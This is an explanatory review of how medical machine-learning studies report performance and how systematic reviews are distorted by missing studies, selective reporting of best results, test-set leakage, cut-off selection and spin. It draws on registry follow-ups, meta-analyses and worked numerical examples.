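# Publication bias and non-comparable performance metrics in reviews of medical machine-learning studies

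## How medical machine-learning studies are scored and reviewed

Medical machine-learning models learn from the records or images of past patients to diagnose disease or predict outcomes in new ones. People use systematic reviews to judge how well these models work in general, rather than in one hospital. A systematic review finds the studies on one question by a method fixed in advance and compares their results, but this comparison is unreliable for machine-learning studies.

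Two papers may describe models that detect the same disease on the same kind of scan, with one reporting an AUC of 0.93 and the other an accuracy of 95%. These figures don't show which model is better because they measure different things. AUC, the area under a curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Accuracy is the share of its yes-or-no predictions that are correct. If one patient in twenty is ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate. The two teams may also have tested their models on easier or harder patients, and a third team may have built a model that did badly and never published the results.

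### How a study tests a model

A primary study, as opposed to a review, builds or tests a model. It starts with cases whose correct answers have been decided by a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts. The researchers fit the model on some of these cases, called the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the correct answers. They often keep other cases for choosing between versions of the model. They hold back a final group, the test set, until the end, because a model can memorise the cases it was trained on and score very well on them but fail on new ones.

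Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the training data. Teams with few cases often use cross-validation: they split the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or time. This is a harder test because the scanners may differ, and so may the case mix, meaning the make-up of the patients and how hard their cases are to tell apart.

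Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, describe a flaw that only testing on data from another source is likely to expose. In collections of chest X-rays, some images of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) show the drain already inserted to treat it. A model can score well by detecting the drain, which an undiagnosed patient would not have. Test images from the same collection also show drains, so the model's score on them stays high.

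How much performance a model loses when tested on new patients varies. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of liver-cancer models in which specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the model clears, was 92% in internal validation and 84% in external validation. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, barely differed (84% and 85%). These are averages over different sets of results, so they are only a rough guide to how much performance a single model would lose on new patients.

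Internal validation is also unreliable if information about the test cases leaks into the training. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe studies that split several scans of one person between the training and test sets, so the model could learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. Other teams used the full dataset to select the most informative features before dividing it. Information can also leak gradually, when researchers repeatedly check the cross-validation score and adjust the method until it suits those particular cases. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer" and cite Skocik and colleagues, who obtained better-than-chance scores in this way on randomly generated data, where there was nothing to learn.

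### What reviewers do with the results

Here, a reviewer is someone who carries out a systematic review, and a journal's referees are called peer reviewers. Reviewers choose the question and the criteria for including studies, search databases, discard papers with irrelevant titles, read the remaining papers in full and copy the numbers into a standard form. Two people usually screen the papers independently. Reviewers also use a published checklist to judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design or analysis is to have distorted its result.

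Some reviewers also do a meta-analysis, which pools several studies' results into one estimate. The estimate is essentially a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise results. Reviewers normally judge a result's precision from its confidence interval (CI), a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If a study reports an AUC without a CI, reviewers have to guess how much weight to give it.

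Reviews of medical models usually combine study results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true result to differ between studies and estimates by how much. This variation, beyond what chance would produce, is called heterogeneity. The analysis gives a confidence interval for the average result and, optionally, a prediction interval, the range in which the true result of a new, similar study is expected to fall. When heterogeneity is large, the prediction interval can be many times wider than the confidence interval, and statisticians disagree about whether the average is still useful.

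### One test set in numbers

A test set might contain 200 patients, 50 of whom have the disease according to the reference standard. The model gives each patient a score and flags those who score above a cut-off, called the operating point. Comparing the model's predictions with the reference standard gives four counts, which form a contingency table, or two-by-two table.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
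|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 42 true positives | 12 false positives | 54 |
| Model clears | 8 false negatives | 138 true negatives | 146 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A performance metric is a number that summarises how well a model's outputs match the truth. Four common ones follow directly from the table:

- Sensitivity = 42 / 50 = 0.84.
- Specificity = 138 / 150 = 0.92.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease = 42 / 54 = 0.78.
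- Accuracy = (42 + 138) / 200 = 0.90.

The same model, tested on the same patients, has produced four different scores, from 0.78 to 0.92, and a paper may report any one of them. PPV and accuracy would also change if the disease were rarer or more common. Anyone who has the four counts can compute all of these metrics, but one metric alone isn't enough to recover the counts. An accuracy of 0.90 on these 200 patients could also come from a model that correctly classifies all 150 healthy people but finds only 30 of the 50 ill ones, missing 20 cases instead of the first model's 8.

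AUC can't be calculated from the table, because the table records results at only one cut-off. If the researchers move the cut-off through every possible value and plot sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, they get the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUC is the area under it. It equals the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. The 50 ill and 150 healthy patients in the example form 7,500 possible pairs, so if the model has an AUC of 0.93, the ill patient has the higher score in about 6,975 of them. With random scoring, that would happen in about half the pairs. AUC is convenient because it can be calculated without choosing a cut-off, but a clinic that uses the model has to choose one.

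Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed ones. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of having a disease, about 30 of them will have it. The Dice score measures how far a model's outline of a tumour or organ on a scan overlaps an expert's. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

### Missing studies, missing results and generous wording

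Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. If the model had reached an AUC of only 0.61, for example, the team might not have submitted the work, or a journal might have rejected it because of the low score. A reviewer searching the literature would then never learn of the study.

Selective reporting happens within a published study. A team may train five models, test each on two groups of patients, and publish only the best of the ten results. *Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image-Based Hepatocellular Carcinoma Diagnosis* (2023), a meta-analysis of liver-cancer models, illustrates how much such a choice can raise reported performance. It first pooled all 102 contingency tables from 30 studies and got an AUC of 0.95. When it kept only the most accurate table from each study, the AUC rose to 0.98, sensitivity from 89% to 93%, and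 specificity from 90% to 95%. The meta-analysis reported both sets of results, but a team that selects its best result before publishing may leave no record of the other nine.

Spin is wording that makes findings look better than the data support, and it can appear even when a paper's numbers are complete and correct. A paper might print the whole table above and still conclude in its abstract that the model is ready for clinics, though nobody has tried it outside the hospital that supplied the data. In 2021 the radiology news site AuntMinnie included in a list of the field's known weaknesses a 2020 report that many imaging studies were of poor quality and exaggerated their claims. A reviewer can avoid most spin by extracting the counts and ignoring the abstract. Selective reporting is harder to detect, and publication bias is harder still, because no single paper contains any sign of it.

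### What large reviews found, early and late

Reviewers encountered these problems as soon as they tried to combine results across studies. Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, searched for studies that compared deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) with health professionals on medical images. Their search returned 31,587 records, of which 82 studies qualified. Only 69 of the 82 gave enough data to rebuild a contingency table, and sensitivity across those 69 ranged from 9.7% to 100%. Twenty-five studies had external validation, and 14 of these tested the models and the professionals on the same sample.

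Liu and colleagues' main finding, that deep learning performed as well as professionals, rests on 14 of 82 studies. Pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. Liu and colleagues used the contingency table with the highest accuracy from each study, so the figures reflect each study's best result. They also wrote that poor reporting limited reliable interpretation of the accuracy figures.

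Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, reviewed a broader set of studies and dropped the requirement for a human comparison. They selected 503 studies from 11,921 abstracts and pooled 279 of them (one passage of the paper gives 273, but its 82 eye, 115 chest and 82 breast studies add up to 279). The pooled AUCs looked excellent, ranging from 0.933 to 1 for three eye diseases, 0.864 to 0.937 for lung nodules and lung cancer, and 0.868 to 0.909 for breast cancer.

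The studies behind those averages were weaker than the averages suggest. Of the 279 studies, 50 had external validation and 10 used prospective data, which researchers collected for the study as patients came in. None had calculated in advance how many patients the test required. Very few reported a contingency table, and some gave only metrics from computer science, such as the Dice score or the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and PPV). Some papers used "validation" to mean a test on outside data and others used it for the cases on which they had tuned the model, so Aggarwal and colleagues sometimes had trouble telling whether an independent test had taken place. The pooled sensitivity for pneumothorax on X-ray had a confidence interval of 0.433 to 1.004, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

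The reviews excluded preprints and conference papers to appraise what peer-reviewed journals were publishing. That is a fair aim, but it limited the pooled averages to studies that journals had chosen to publish.

In a third early review, published in *The BMJ*, Nagendran and colleagues looked for randomised trials of deep learning in medical imaging. According to Health Imaging's *5 findings that could spur imaging AI researchers*, they found one US-registered trial that met their criteria, when the Food and Drug Administration had approved at least 16 such algorithms for marketing.

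*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies published between 2015 and 2026. Only 451 reported an AUC, so more than half could not enter the main analysis. The reviewers could identify calibration in 385. In 161 studies, researchers measured performance on the same data they used to build the model, and only two studies did nothing but test an existing model. Using a checklist, the reviewers rated 962 studies at high risk of bias, 101 at unclear risk and none at low risk.

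External testing seems to have become more common. About a third of the neurosurgery studies tested their model on patients from another place or a later period, compared with fewer than a fifth of the studies that Aggarwal and colleagues pooled, though the two reviews cover different fields and may not have counted in the same way. Studies that met the stricter standard of both prospective data and external validation were still rare, at 51 (4.8%).

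The pooled AUC in neurosurgery was 0.86, with a confidence interval of 0.849 to 0.862 and a prediction interval of 0.68 to 0.94. The average looks precise, but a new model's true AUC could plausibly be mediocre or outstanding. Ghimire and colleagues also pooled the externally validated studies alone, and then the studies not at high risk of bias, and got 0.86 both times. They conclude that the weakest work does not account for the high average. The second result offers limited reassurance because every study in that group was at unclear risk. Neither check accounts for studies that were never published. Only 35 of the 451 AUCs were below 0.70, which the reviewers call consistent with selective publication and selective reporting, though they note other possible causes.

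Similar problems appear outside neurosurgery. Xu and colleagues examined 158 systematic reviews of cancer imaging and found them too varied to combine. Of the reviews' pooled findings that they graded, they rated 58% as low or very low in certainty. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) covers 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. Across those papers, 41 metrics appeared only once, and only one paper gave confidence intervals.

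## Studies that are registered but never published

Some studies that never reach a journal still appear in registries. Researchers who register a study on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US database, describe their plans and receive an identifier called an NCT number. Others can later search for papers that cite the number and count the studies for which they find no paper. Two teams have done this for medical AI and prediction models, and each found published results for only a minority of the registered studies.

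### Completed AI studies

Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, collected the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that had started and finished between January 2010 and December 2023 and whose records mentioned AI or machine learning. Of the 842 studies, 357 were trials, in which researchers assign people to an intervention, and 485 were observational studies, in which they don't. A study could test AI or only use it for analysis.

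The team then searched PubMed and Scopus, two databases of journal articles, for each NCT number. They kept papers that also mentioned AI and were published after the study finished collecting its main data, but discarded protocols and reviews. They also counted results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers can post a summary without writing a paper.

Maru and colleagues could check a full three years of follow-up for the 316 studies completed before 2021. The last row of the table is the total minus the trials.

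| Completed before 2021 | Studies | Results on the registry | Results in a journal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 22 (7.0%) | 52 (16.5%) | 65 (20.6%) |
| All trials | 136 | 15 (11.0%) | 34 (25.0%) | 41 (30.1%) |
| Randomised trials only | 74 | 9 (12.2%) | 23 (31.1%) | 27 (36.5%) |
| Observational studies | 180 | 7 (3.9%) | 18 (10.0%) | 24 (13.3%) |

The observational row matters most for reviews of model performance, because a study that only measures a model's accuracy usually doesn't assign participants to interventions. About one in eight of the observational studies had disclosed results.

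The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that 17.7% of all 842 studies had disclosed results and concluded that over 80% were still undisclosed three years after completion. But 526 of the 842 had finished in 2021 or later, so three years had not yet passed for them. A *Correction* (2025) published a month later based the main figure on the 316 older studies, of which 20.6% had disclosed results. The undisclosed share fell only from 82.3% to 79.4%.

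The corrected paper contains another error. It reports that nonrandomised trials posted results on the registry more often than randomised ones, at 24% against 11.3%. The 24% is based on 37 postings, but 37 is the total for all trials. Randomised trials account for 23 of these, which leaves 14 of the 154 nonrandomised trials, or 9.1%, so nonrandomised trials posted results less often.

Some of the missing results might be in preprints, which computer scientists often consider sufficient publication. Maru and colleagues searched six preprint servers and found only eight studies with a preprint and no other results. Including them would raise the original 17.7% to 18.6%. The search probably missed some preprints because it could only find those linked to an NCT number, which machine-learning teams may see no reason to cite.

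Publication may be getting more common. Of the studies completed in 2018, 9% were published within three years, compared with 17% of those from 2019 and 22% of those from 2020. The median time to publication also fell, from 723 days to 385, but at least some of that fall may be an artefact, because the search for papers took place in February 2024, too early to catch the slowest papers from studies completed in 2020.

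### Planned prediction models

*Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) examined the narrower question of how often a plan to build or test a clinical prediction model leads to a paper about that model. It covered only observational studies, and included models based on ordinary regression as well as machine learning. A keyword search found 1,465 records registered between January 2000 and March 2022, of which 928 remained after the team read them and removed duplicates.

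By November 2023, the team had found 170 matching papers for 137 of the 928 records (14.8%). Because many of the studies were recent, the team also estimated the share published within a given time of the study's start, counting each record only for the period they could observe. The estimates were 2.8% at two years, 12.3% at five and 27.8% at ten (CI 22.6% to 33.0%). About half of the records dated from 2020 or later, so the ten-year estimate depends on the older ones.

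White and colleagues found 697 papers linked to 254 of the records, but most were not about the planned model. Some were protocols, and others examined single risk factors. At least 117 records therefore had a linked paper but no published model.

Of the 928 records, 704 planned a new model, and about a third of those also mentioned validating it. Only 182 planned to validate an existing model. The abstract gives this group as 24% of the total, but 182 of 928 is 19.6%. The 24% seems to cover every record outside the 704, including those whose type was unclear. Teams planned new models about four times as often as they planned to validate existing ones, so external validation would be scarce even if every registered study were published in a journal.

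### Why 20.6% and 27.8% are not comparable

The two figures don't show that prediction-model studies are published slightly more often than AI studies in general, mainly because the figures have different denominators. Maru and colleagues counted only completed studies. In White and colleagues' sample, only 252 records (27%) were marked complete, while 326 were still recruiting patients and 136 had an unknown status, usually because nobody had updated them. A study that is still recruiting would not be expected to have published its results yet. The choice of denominator can change the publication rate considerably. If all 137 records with a paper had been among the 252 complete ones, the rate for completed studies would have been 54%, although the real rate is probably lower.

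Maru and colleagues also counted time from when a study finished collecting its main data, whereas White and colleagues counted from when the study began, which can be years earlier. Maru and colleagues accepted results posted on the registry as disclosure, but White and colleagues required a journal paper.

Finally, the two teams matched papers to records in different ways. Maru and colleagues used the NCT number plus an AI term, so they could miss a paper that left the number out of its abstract, or count a side paper that mentioned AI as the study's result. White and colleagues also used a tool that suggests papers similar to a record even when they don't cite its number, and it produced 18 of the 170 matches. They then read titles and abstracts to check that each paper was about the planned model, which makes their matches more reliable and their definition of success stricter.

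### How other medical research compares

Medical researchers left results unpublished long before they used AI. Maru and colleagues found that researchers had disclosed results for 30.1% of AI trials, and compare this with earlier figures from other fields: 60.7% of cancer trials within two years, 46.3% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health within 30 months, and 35.9% of trials run by US academic medical centres within two years. The rate for AI trials was lower even though researchers had more time to disclose the results. At one Spanish hospital, however, the rate was 31% within three years, almost the same as for AI. Maru and colleagues also note that registration and disclosure may have been compulsory for many of the non-AI trials.

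Even trials of failed drugs seem to be published more often than AI trials. *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology* (2026) followed 57 trials of cancer compounds that had been dropped from development. Two years after closure, 40% had a full publication or report. For randomised trials, *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025) found that 20.5% of 347 trials approved in 2016 had made no results available, compared with 63.5% of the randomised AI trials. The trials approved in 2016 had much longer to report, so the true difference is smaller than it looks.

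Publication rates depend heavily on whether follow-up starts at registration or at ethics approval. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* (2014) combined earlier follow-ups and found that about 60% of studies were published within five years of registration, but only about 30% within five years of ethics approval. White and colleagues' five-year rate of 12.3% is lower than both.

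The thoroughness of the search also matters. *Publication and reporting of test accuracy studies registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2014) covered 418 studies of diagnostic tests, which are probably the most similar to model studies, and found papers for 54% after searching three databases and writing to investigators. Neither Maru's team nor White's reports writing to anyone, so some of their missing studies may have been published without an NCT number, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

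### Whether the missing results were worse

Missing studies bias a review only if their results differ from the published ones. For an average such as a mean AUC:

bias = share of studies unpublished × (mean of published results − mean of unpublished results)

Suppose 79.4% of studies are unpublished and the published models have a mean AUC of 0.86. If the unpublished models also average 0.86, the bias is zero, however many are missing. If they average 0.80, the mean for all studies is 0.812, and the published literature overstates it by about 0.05. The registry follow-ups estimate the first term of the formula but not the second, because neither team had the unpublished results.

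Some registered studies go unpublished for reasons other than poor results. White and colleagues suggest that some teams could not recruit enough patients or ran short of money. Industry sponsorship was less common among their records (4.8%) than among registered interventional studies (27%). Several teams had planned to set up a patient database first and build the model afterwards, and a study that ended before a model was trained would have no AUC to report. White and colleagues also think that journals reject models with mediocre scores and that researchers, expecting this, don't submit them, but they say the extent of this is unknown.

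Counts of negative results in journals give some evidence of the direction of publication bias. Kocak, Bulut and colleagues (2023), in *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)*, randomly sampled 149 papers from leading radiology journals. Radiomics uses many measurements from a scan, such as texture and shape, to predict a diagnosis or outcome. According to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), only one of the 149 papers was negative. An older count of 1,915 papers on prognostic markers in cancer, cited in *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*, found that over 90% reported a positive association and under 1.5% were purely negative.

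A success rate of 148 in 149 is implausible for honest attempts at a difficult prediction problem. But the count doesn't show why failures are missing. Teams may have abandoned those studies, journals may have rejected them, or authors may have reported only the analyses that worked. Many of the papers were also unlikely to report a negative result, since Kocak and colleagues found that nearly half never compared the radiomic method with a non-radiomic one.

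Publication speed is another possible sign of publication bias. Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016), in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, gathered the primary studies behind 92 meta-analyses of medical tests and found the dates of both the end of recruitment and publication for 471 of them. They scored each test by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.76 for a model with sensitivity 0.84 and specificity 0.92). The median time from the end of recruitment to publication was 22 months for studies in the more accurate half and 27 months for those in the less accurate half. The delay arose before submission to the journal that eventually published the study, either because researchers were slower to write up disappointing results or because other journals had already rejected them.

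The correlation between accuracy and publication delay was weak, at −0.22, and a later analysis of imaging studies, *Reporting bias*, put it at −0.11. The gap is larger for drug trials. In *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* (2013), positive trials took a median of 2.1 years to be published and negative trials took 3.2. Korevaar and colleagues suspect that the delay is a sign of a larger problem, because each rejection makes a paper less likely to be published. They could not test this because all of their studies had been published.

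Conference abstracts allow a more direct test, because they report an accuracy figure whether or not a full paper follows. In *Reporting bias in imaging research*, Cherpak, Korevaar and colleagues traced 405 abstracts from a large radiology meeting and found that 71% had become full papers within five years. The mean Youden's index was 0.76 for the abstracts that became papers and 0.72 for the rest. The association between higher accuracy and publication was no longer clear in the final analysis, which adjusted for other features of the abstracts. Korevaar and colleagues cite two smaller follow-ups, in stroke and ophthalmology, that found no association.

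These results are evidence against a strong bias between abstract and paper. They can't rule one out earlier, because a team with a poor result may never write an abstract. The abstracts also covered diagnostic tests in general, and a machine-learning team has more chances to drop a bad result because it can retrain its model many times before telling anyone about it. The missing results are probably somewhat worse than the published ones, but nobody has measured by how much.

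### Studies outside the registries

Most medical machine-learning studies are never registered. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register clinical trials before they begin. The rule doesn't apply to retrospective model studies, because they use existing scans or records and assign nobody to a treatment. In a podcast from the journal *Clinical Chemistry*, Korevaar said the rule also doesn't cover diagnostic accuracy studies, and that only 15% of the published ones had been registered. By contrast, 94.2% of the randomised trials approved in 2016 were registered.

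A retrospective study can also end without leaving other traces. A team that gives up on a model built from a public dataset has recruited no patients and may not have needed a grant, so the only record of the attempt could be files on its own computers.

Only a small share of studies appears to be registered. White and colleagues found 928 registered prediction-model studies across all of medicine in 22 years, while Ghimire and colleagues' review found 1,063 published studies in neurosurgery alone. White and colleagues say their publication rates may be too high for the field as a whole, since most of their sample had registered in advance and less careful teams may publish even less. They call the true extent of non-publication speculative because there is no list of unregistered studies.

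If more studies were registered, reviewers would at least have a total against which to compare the number published. White and colleagues want registries to add a field that marks a study as a prediction model, so that others would not have to read 1,465 records by hand. Maru and colleagues urge researchers to post summary results on the registry even when not required to, so that reviewers can still find results that no journal will publish.

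Registration works less well for retrospective studies than for trials. A team with an existing dataset can test its model first and register the study only if the result looks good, whereas a trial has no results until patients have been treated. Of White and colleagues' 928 records, 74 described a study that was already complete when it was registered.

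## Choosing which results to report within a study

A team with an existing dataset can test many versions of a model before publishing. Researchers choose which patients to include, which outcome to predict, which predictors to use (inputs such as age or a blood result), what type of model to fit and how to divide the data into training and test sets. Each combination gives a slightly different score, so selective reporting can inflate the published score even if every calculation is correct.

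### Ways to reach a better score

*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White and colleagues, 2023) lists ways to raise an AUC. Some are crude, such as rounding 0.79 up to 0.8 to reach a threshold, but most look like ordinary modelling. A team can try logistic regression and then decision trees, fill in missing values by another method, or change the age at which it counts a patient as old. It can collect more patients until the AUC reaches a target. It can also change the random seed, a number that determines how the software shuffles patients into training and test sets, and keep the split that gives the highest AUC. White and colleagues accept that some of these steps are legitimate if the team validates the model properly and discloses how many models it fitted.

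Changing the outcome a model predicts can greatly change its reported performance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. Both results are correct, but a team that saw both might report only the accuracy. A hospital team faces a similar choice if it can predict either whether a patient will die, which is rare, or how long the patient will stay.

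Researchers also make choices while preparing the data, such as which measurements to keep and how to transform them. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, treats these choices as hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose and the model doesn't learn. Researchers know that tuning a model's other settings on the test data is a mistake, but they often overlook the same mistake when preparing data.

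Readers rarely learn how many versions of a model a team tried. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021) counted 152 models in 62 cancer papers, or about 2.5 per paper. This gives a rough idea of how many were tried, but the count can include only the models that teams disclosed.

### How much the best score is inflated

The inflation depends on the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from its true value because of the chance make-up of the test set. An AUC of 0.80 measured on the earlier example's 50 ill and 150 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.04. Suppose a team tests ten equally good models, each with this standard error. Some will score above their true AUC and others below it, purely by luck. On average, the best of the ten will score too high by:

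inflation = standard error × d × √(1 − ρ)

Here d is 1.54, the average maximum of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the inflation is 0.04 × 1.54 = 0.062.

Errors are independent only if each model has its own test patients. Teams normally test all their models on the same patients, so an easy test set raises all ten scores together. This shared rise doesn't help one model overtake the others. If the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0.67, the inflation falls to 0.04 × 1.54 × √0.33 = 0.035, and ten models with a true AUC of 0.78 would give a best score of about 0.815 on average.

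| Models tried | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if errors correlate at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.058 |

Reporting only the best score from several models inflates that score most when the models are equally good. If one model is truly better than the rest, it will often score highest for that reason, and its score will be less inflated. Quadrupling the number of test patients would halve the standard error and therefore the inflation. Testing the selected model once on new patients removes the bias.

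Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect of reporting only the best result. They took gene measurements from 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples and shuffled the labels marking each sample as cancerous or healthy, so that there was nothing to learn. They then ran 124 combinations of methods and settings on 20 shuffled versions of each dataset. The median error rate across all runs was 43% for colon and 52% for prostate. When they kept only the best of the 124 results for each shuffled dataset, the median fell to 31% and 41%. The colon figure is less impressive than it looks, because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours and labelling every sample a tumour would give an error rate of 35%.

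Most of this gain came from switching between methods; fine-tuning the settings added little. Boulesteix and Strobl also analysed subsets of the data with the true labels. The best error rate for the colon data stayed at 12–13% whether they used 60% or 95% of the samples. Individual methods did worse with fewer samples, but their scores also varied more, so chance improved the best score more. A small study that reports only its best result can therefore appear as good as a larger one.

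As a remedy, they suggest that teams without a separate test set report their best result alongside the best result from the same methods on shuffled labels. For the colon data, the error rates would be 11% with the real labels and 31% with the shuffled ones. The comparison adjusts for the number of methods tried if the team reruns all of them on the shuffled labels.

Reviewers sometimes select further among the results that studies report. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations* found that 54 of 62 studies reported an accuracy above 70% or an AUC above 0.70. When a study had run several analyses on the same patients and predictors, the reviewers plotted the highest value.

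### Choosing the cut-off on the test set

A team that tests only one model can still report inflated sensitivity or specificity if it uses the test set to choose the cut-off. Teams often pick the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, but in a small test set that cut-off depends partly on which patients were included. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't require a cut-off.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this optimism for a questionnaire, but the same problem affects any score with a cut-off, including a machine-learning model's. They combined data from 44,503 people in 100 studies and treated these people as a complete population. The best cut-off in that population was 8 points, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples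 of each of four sizes and compared each sample's sensitivity with the population's. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| People per sample | Cut-off chosen on the sample | Cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

The average error in specificity stayed below 1 point throughout. Sensitivity was less stable largely because only about 10% of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases. The 100 original studies had a median of 194 participants, so a typical study that picks its own cut-off would overstate sensitivity by about 5 points.

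The chosen cut-off also varied widely, from 2 to 21 in the samples of 100. Researchers who find an unusual best cut-off often conclude that their patients need a different one. Here, every sample came from the same population, so chance alone produced the differences. Levis and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy at every possible cut-off, which would let a reviewer compare studies at the same cut-off.

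### How leakage differs from selection

Leakage of test information into training also inflates scores, but publishing every result wouldn't fix it. When a team reports only the best of ten scores obtained without leakage, each score is a fair estimate by itself, and the bias comes from leaving out the other nine. With leakage, all ten scores may be too high. A larger test set reduces the inflation from selection but may not reduce the inflation from leakage, because the added cases can leak too.

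Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use a broader definition. They count any false relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They describe eight types, in three groups:

- **Poor separation of training and test data (four types).** The team has no test set, prepares the data before splitting it, selects predictors on all the data, or leaves duplicates of the same case in both sets.
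- **Predictors the model shouldn't have (one type).** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- **Test cases that don't match the claim (three types).** The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or be unrepresentative. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

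Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. This doesn't show how common leakage is, because they looked for papers that had already documented errors. They consider 294 a minimum, since most of those papers' authors had checked only the text of the studies, not the code.

The bias is larger when the team searches more thoroughly for predictors, because a more thorough search finds more patterns that exist only in that dataset. *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection* reports averages across six gene datasets. When researchers ranked genes one at a time, selecting them on all the data made the error rate look 3 percentage points too low. With a genetic algorithm, which searches through combinations of genes, the error rate looked 8 points too low.

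Leakage and selection can overlap. Hofman and colleagues count retesting an adjusted model on the same test set as leakage, but a team that does this is also selecting the better of two scores.

### AUC values just above round numbers

Selective reporting may be detectable across thousands of papers even when it can't be seen in a single one. Researchers often describe an AUC above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as excellent and above 0.9 as outstanding, though these thresholds have no scientific basis. White and colleagues reasoned that if researchers rework their analyses to pass a threshold, the literature should contain too many AUCs just above it.

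The researchers downloaded the PubMed database in July 2022 and wrote a program to extract AUCs from the abstracts. It extracted 306,888 values from 96,986 of the more than 19 million abstracts. The main analysis excluded the 92,529 values that were limits of confidence intervals. The researchers counted how many of the remaining values fell in each interval of 0.01 and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that could follow the general rise and fall of the counts but not sudden jumps. They then subtracted the curve from the counts to find intervals with too many or too few values.

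There were too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below 0.8. These irregularities amounted to thousands of values. They remained when the analysis included only the highest AUC from each abstract, or only AUCs from results sections. Confidence interval limits, which authors have less reason to adjust, were generally distributed more smoothly.

The team excluded values reported to only one decimal place, such as 0.8, because rounding would have created false peaks. This may have deepened the dip at exactly 0.80, since some authors write 0.80 as 0.8. But the exclusion removed only 2,106 values and can't explain a shortage that begins well below 0.8.

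Journals could also produce this pattern by rejecting papers that fall short of a threshold. To check, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. The pattern was similar, with many more AUCs just above 0.8. They take this as some evidence that authors cause the pattern, and cite a survey in which 45% of Australian researchers knew of colleagues who had repeated an analysis until the result was significant.

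The inference is reasonable, but journals may still contribute to the problem. Authors may have written a paper for a more selective journal and sent it to *PLOS ONE* after a rejection. They may also aim for 0.8 because they expect editors to want it.

The study is also limited to abstracts, and some authors may have put their best AUC there and reported the others in the full text. It includes all kinds of prediction models, many based on ordinary regression, so it doesn't show how often machine-learning teams do this. The SGEM (2025), a website that appraises medical research, points out that the study had no comparison group apart from the expected smooth curve. No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis.

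The method also detects only selection that aims at a threshold. If every team reported the best of ten models regardless of whether it reached 0.8, AUCs would be too high across the literature, but their distribution could still be smooth. The number of surplus values therefore doesn't measure how much selection inflates AUCs overall.

### Spin in prediction-model papers

Authors can also make a result look better through wording alone. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework to help readers identify such spin in papers on prediction models. Its two categories are misleading interpretation, which covers claims that misstate how well the model performed, and misleading transportability, which covers unsupported claims about where it would work.

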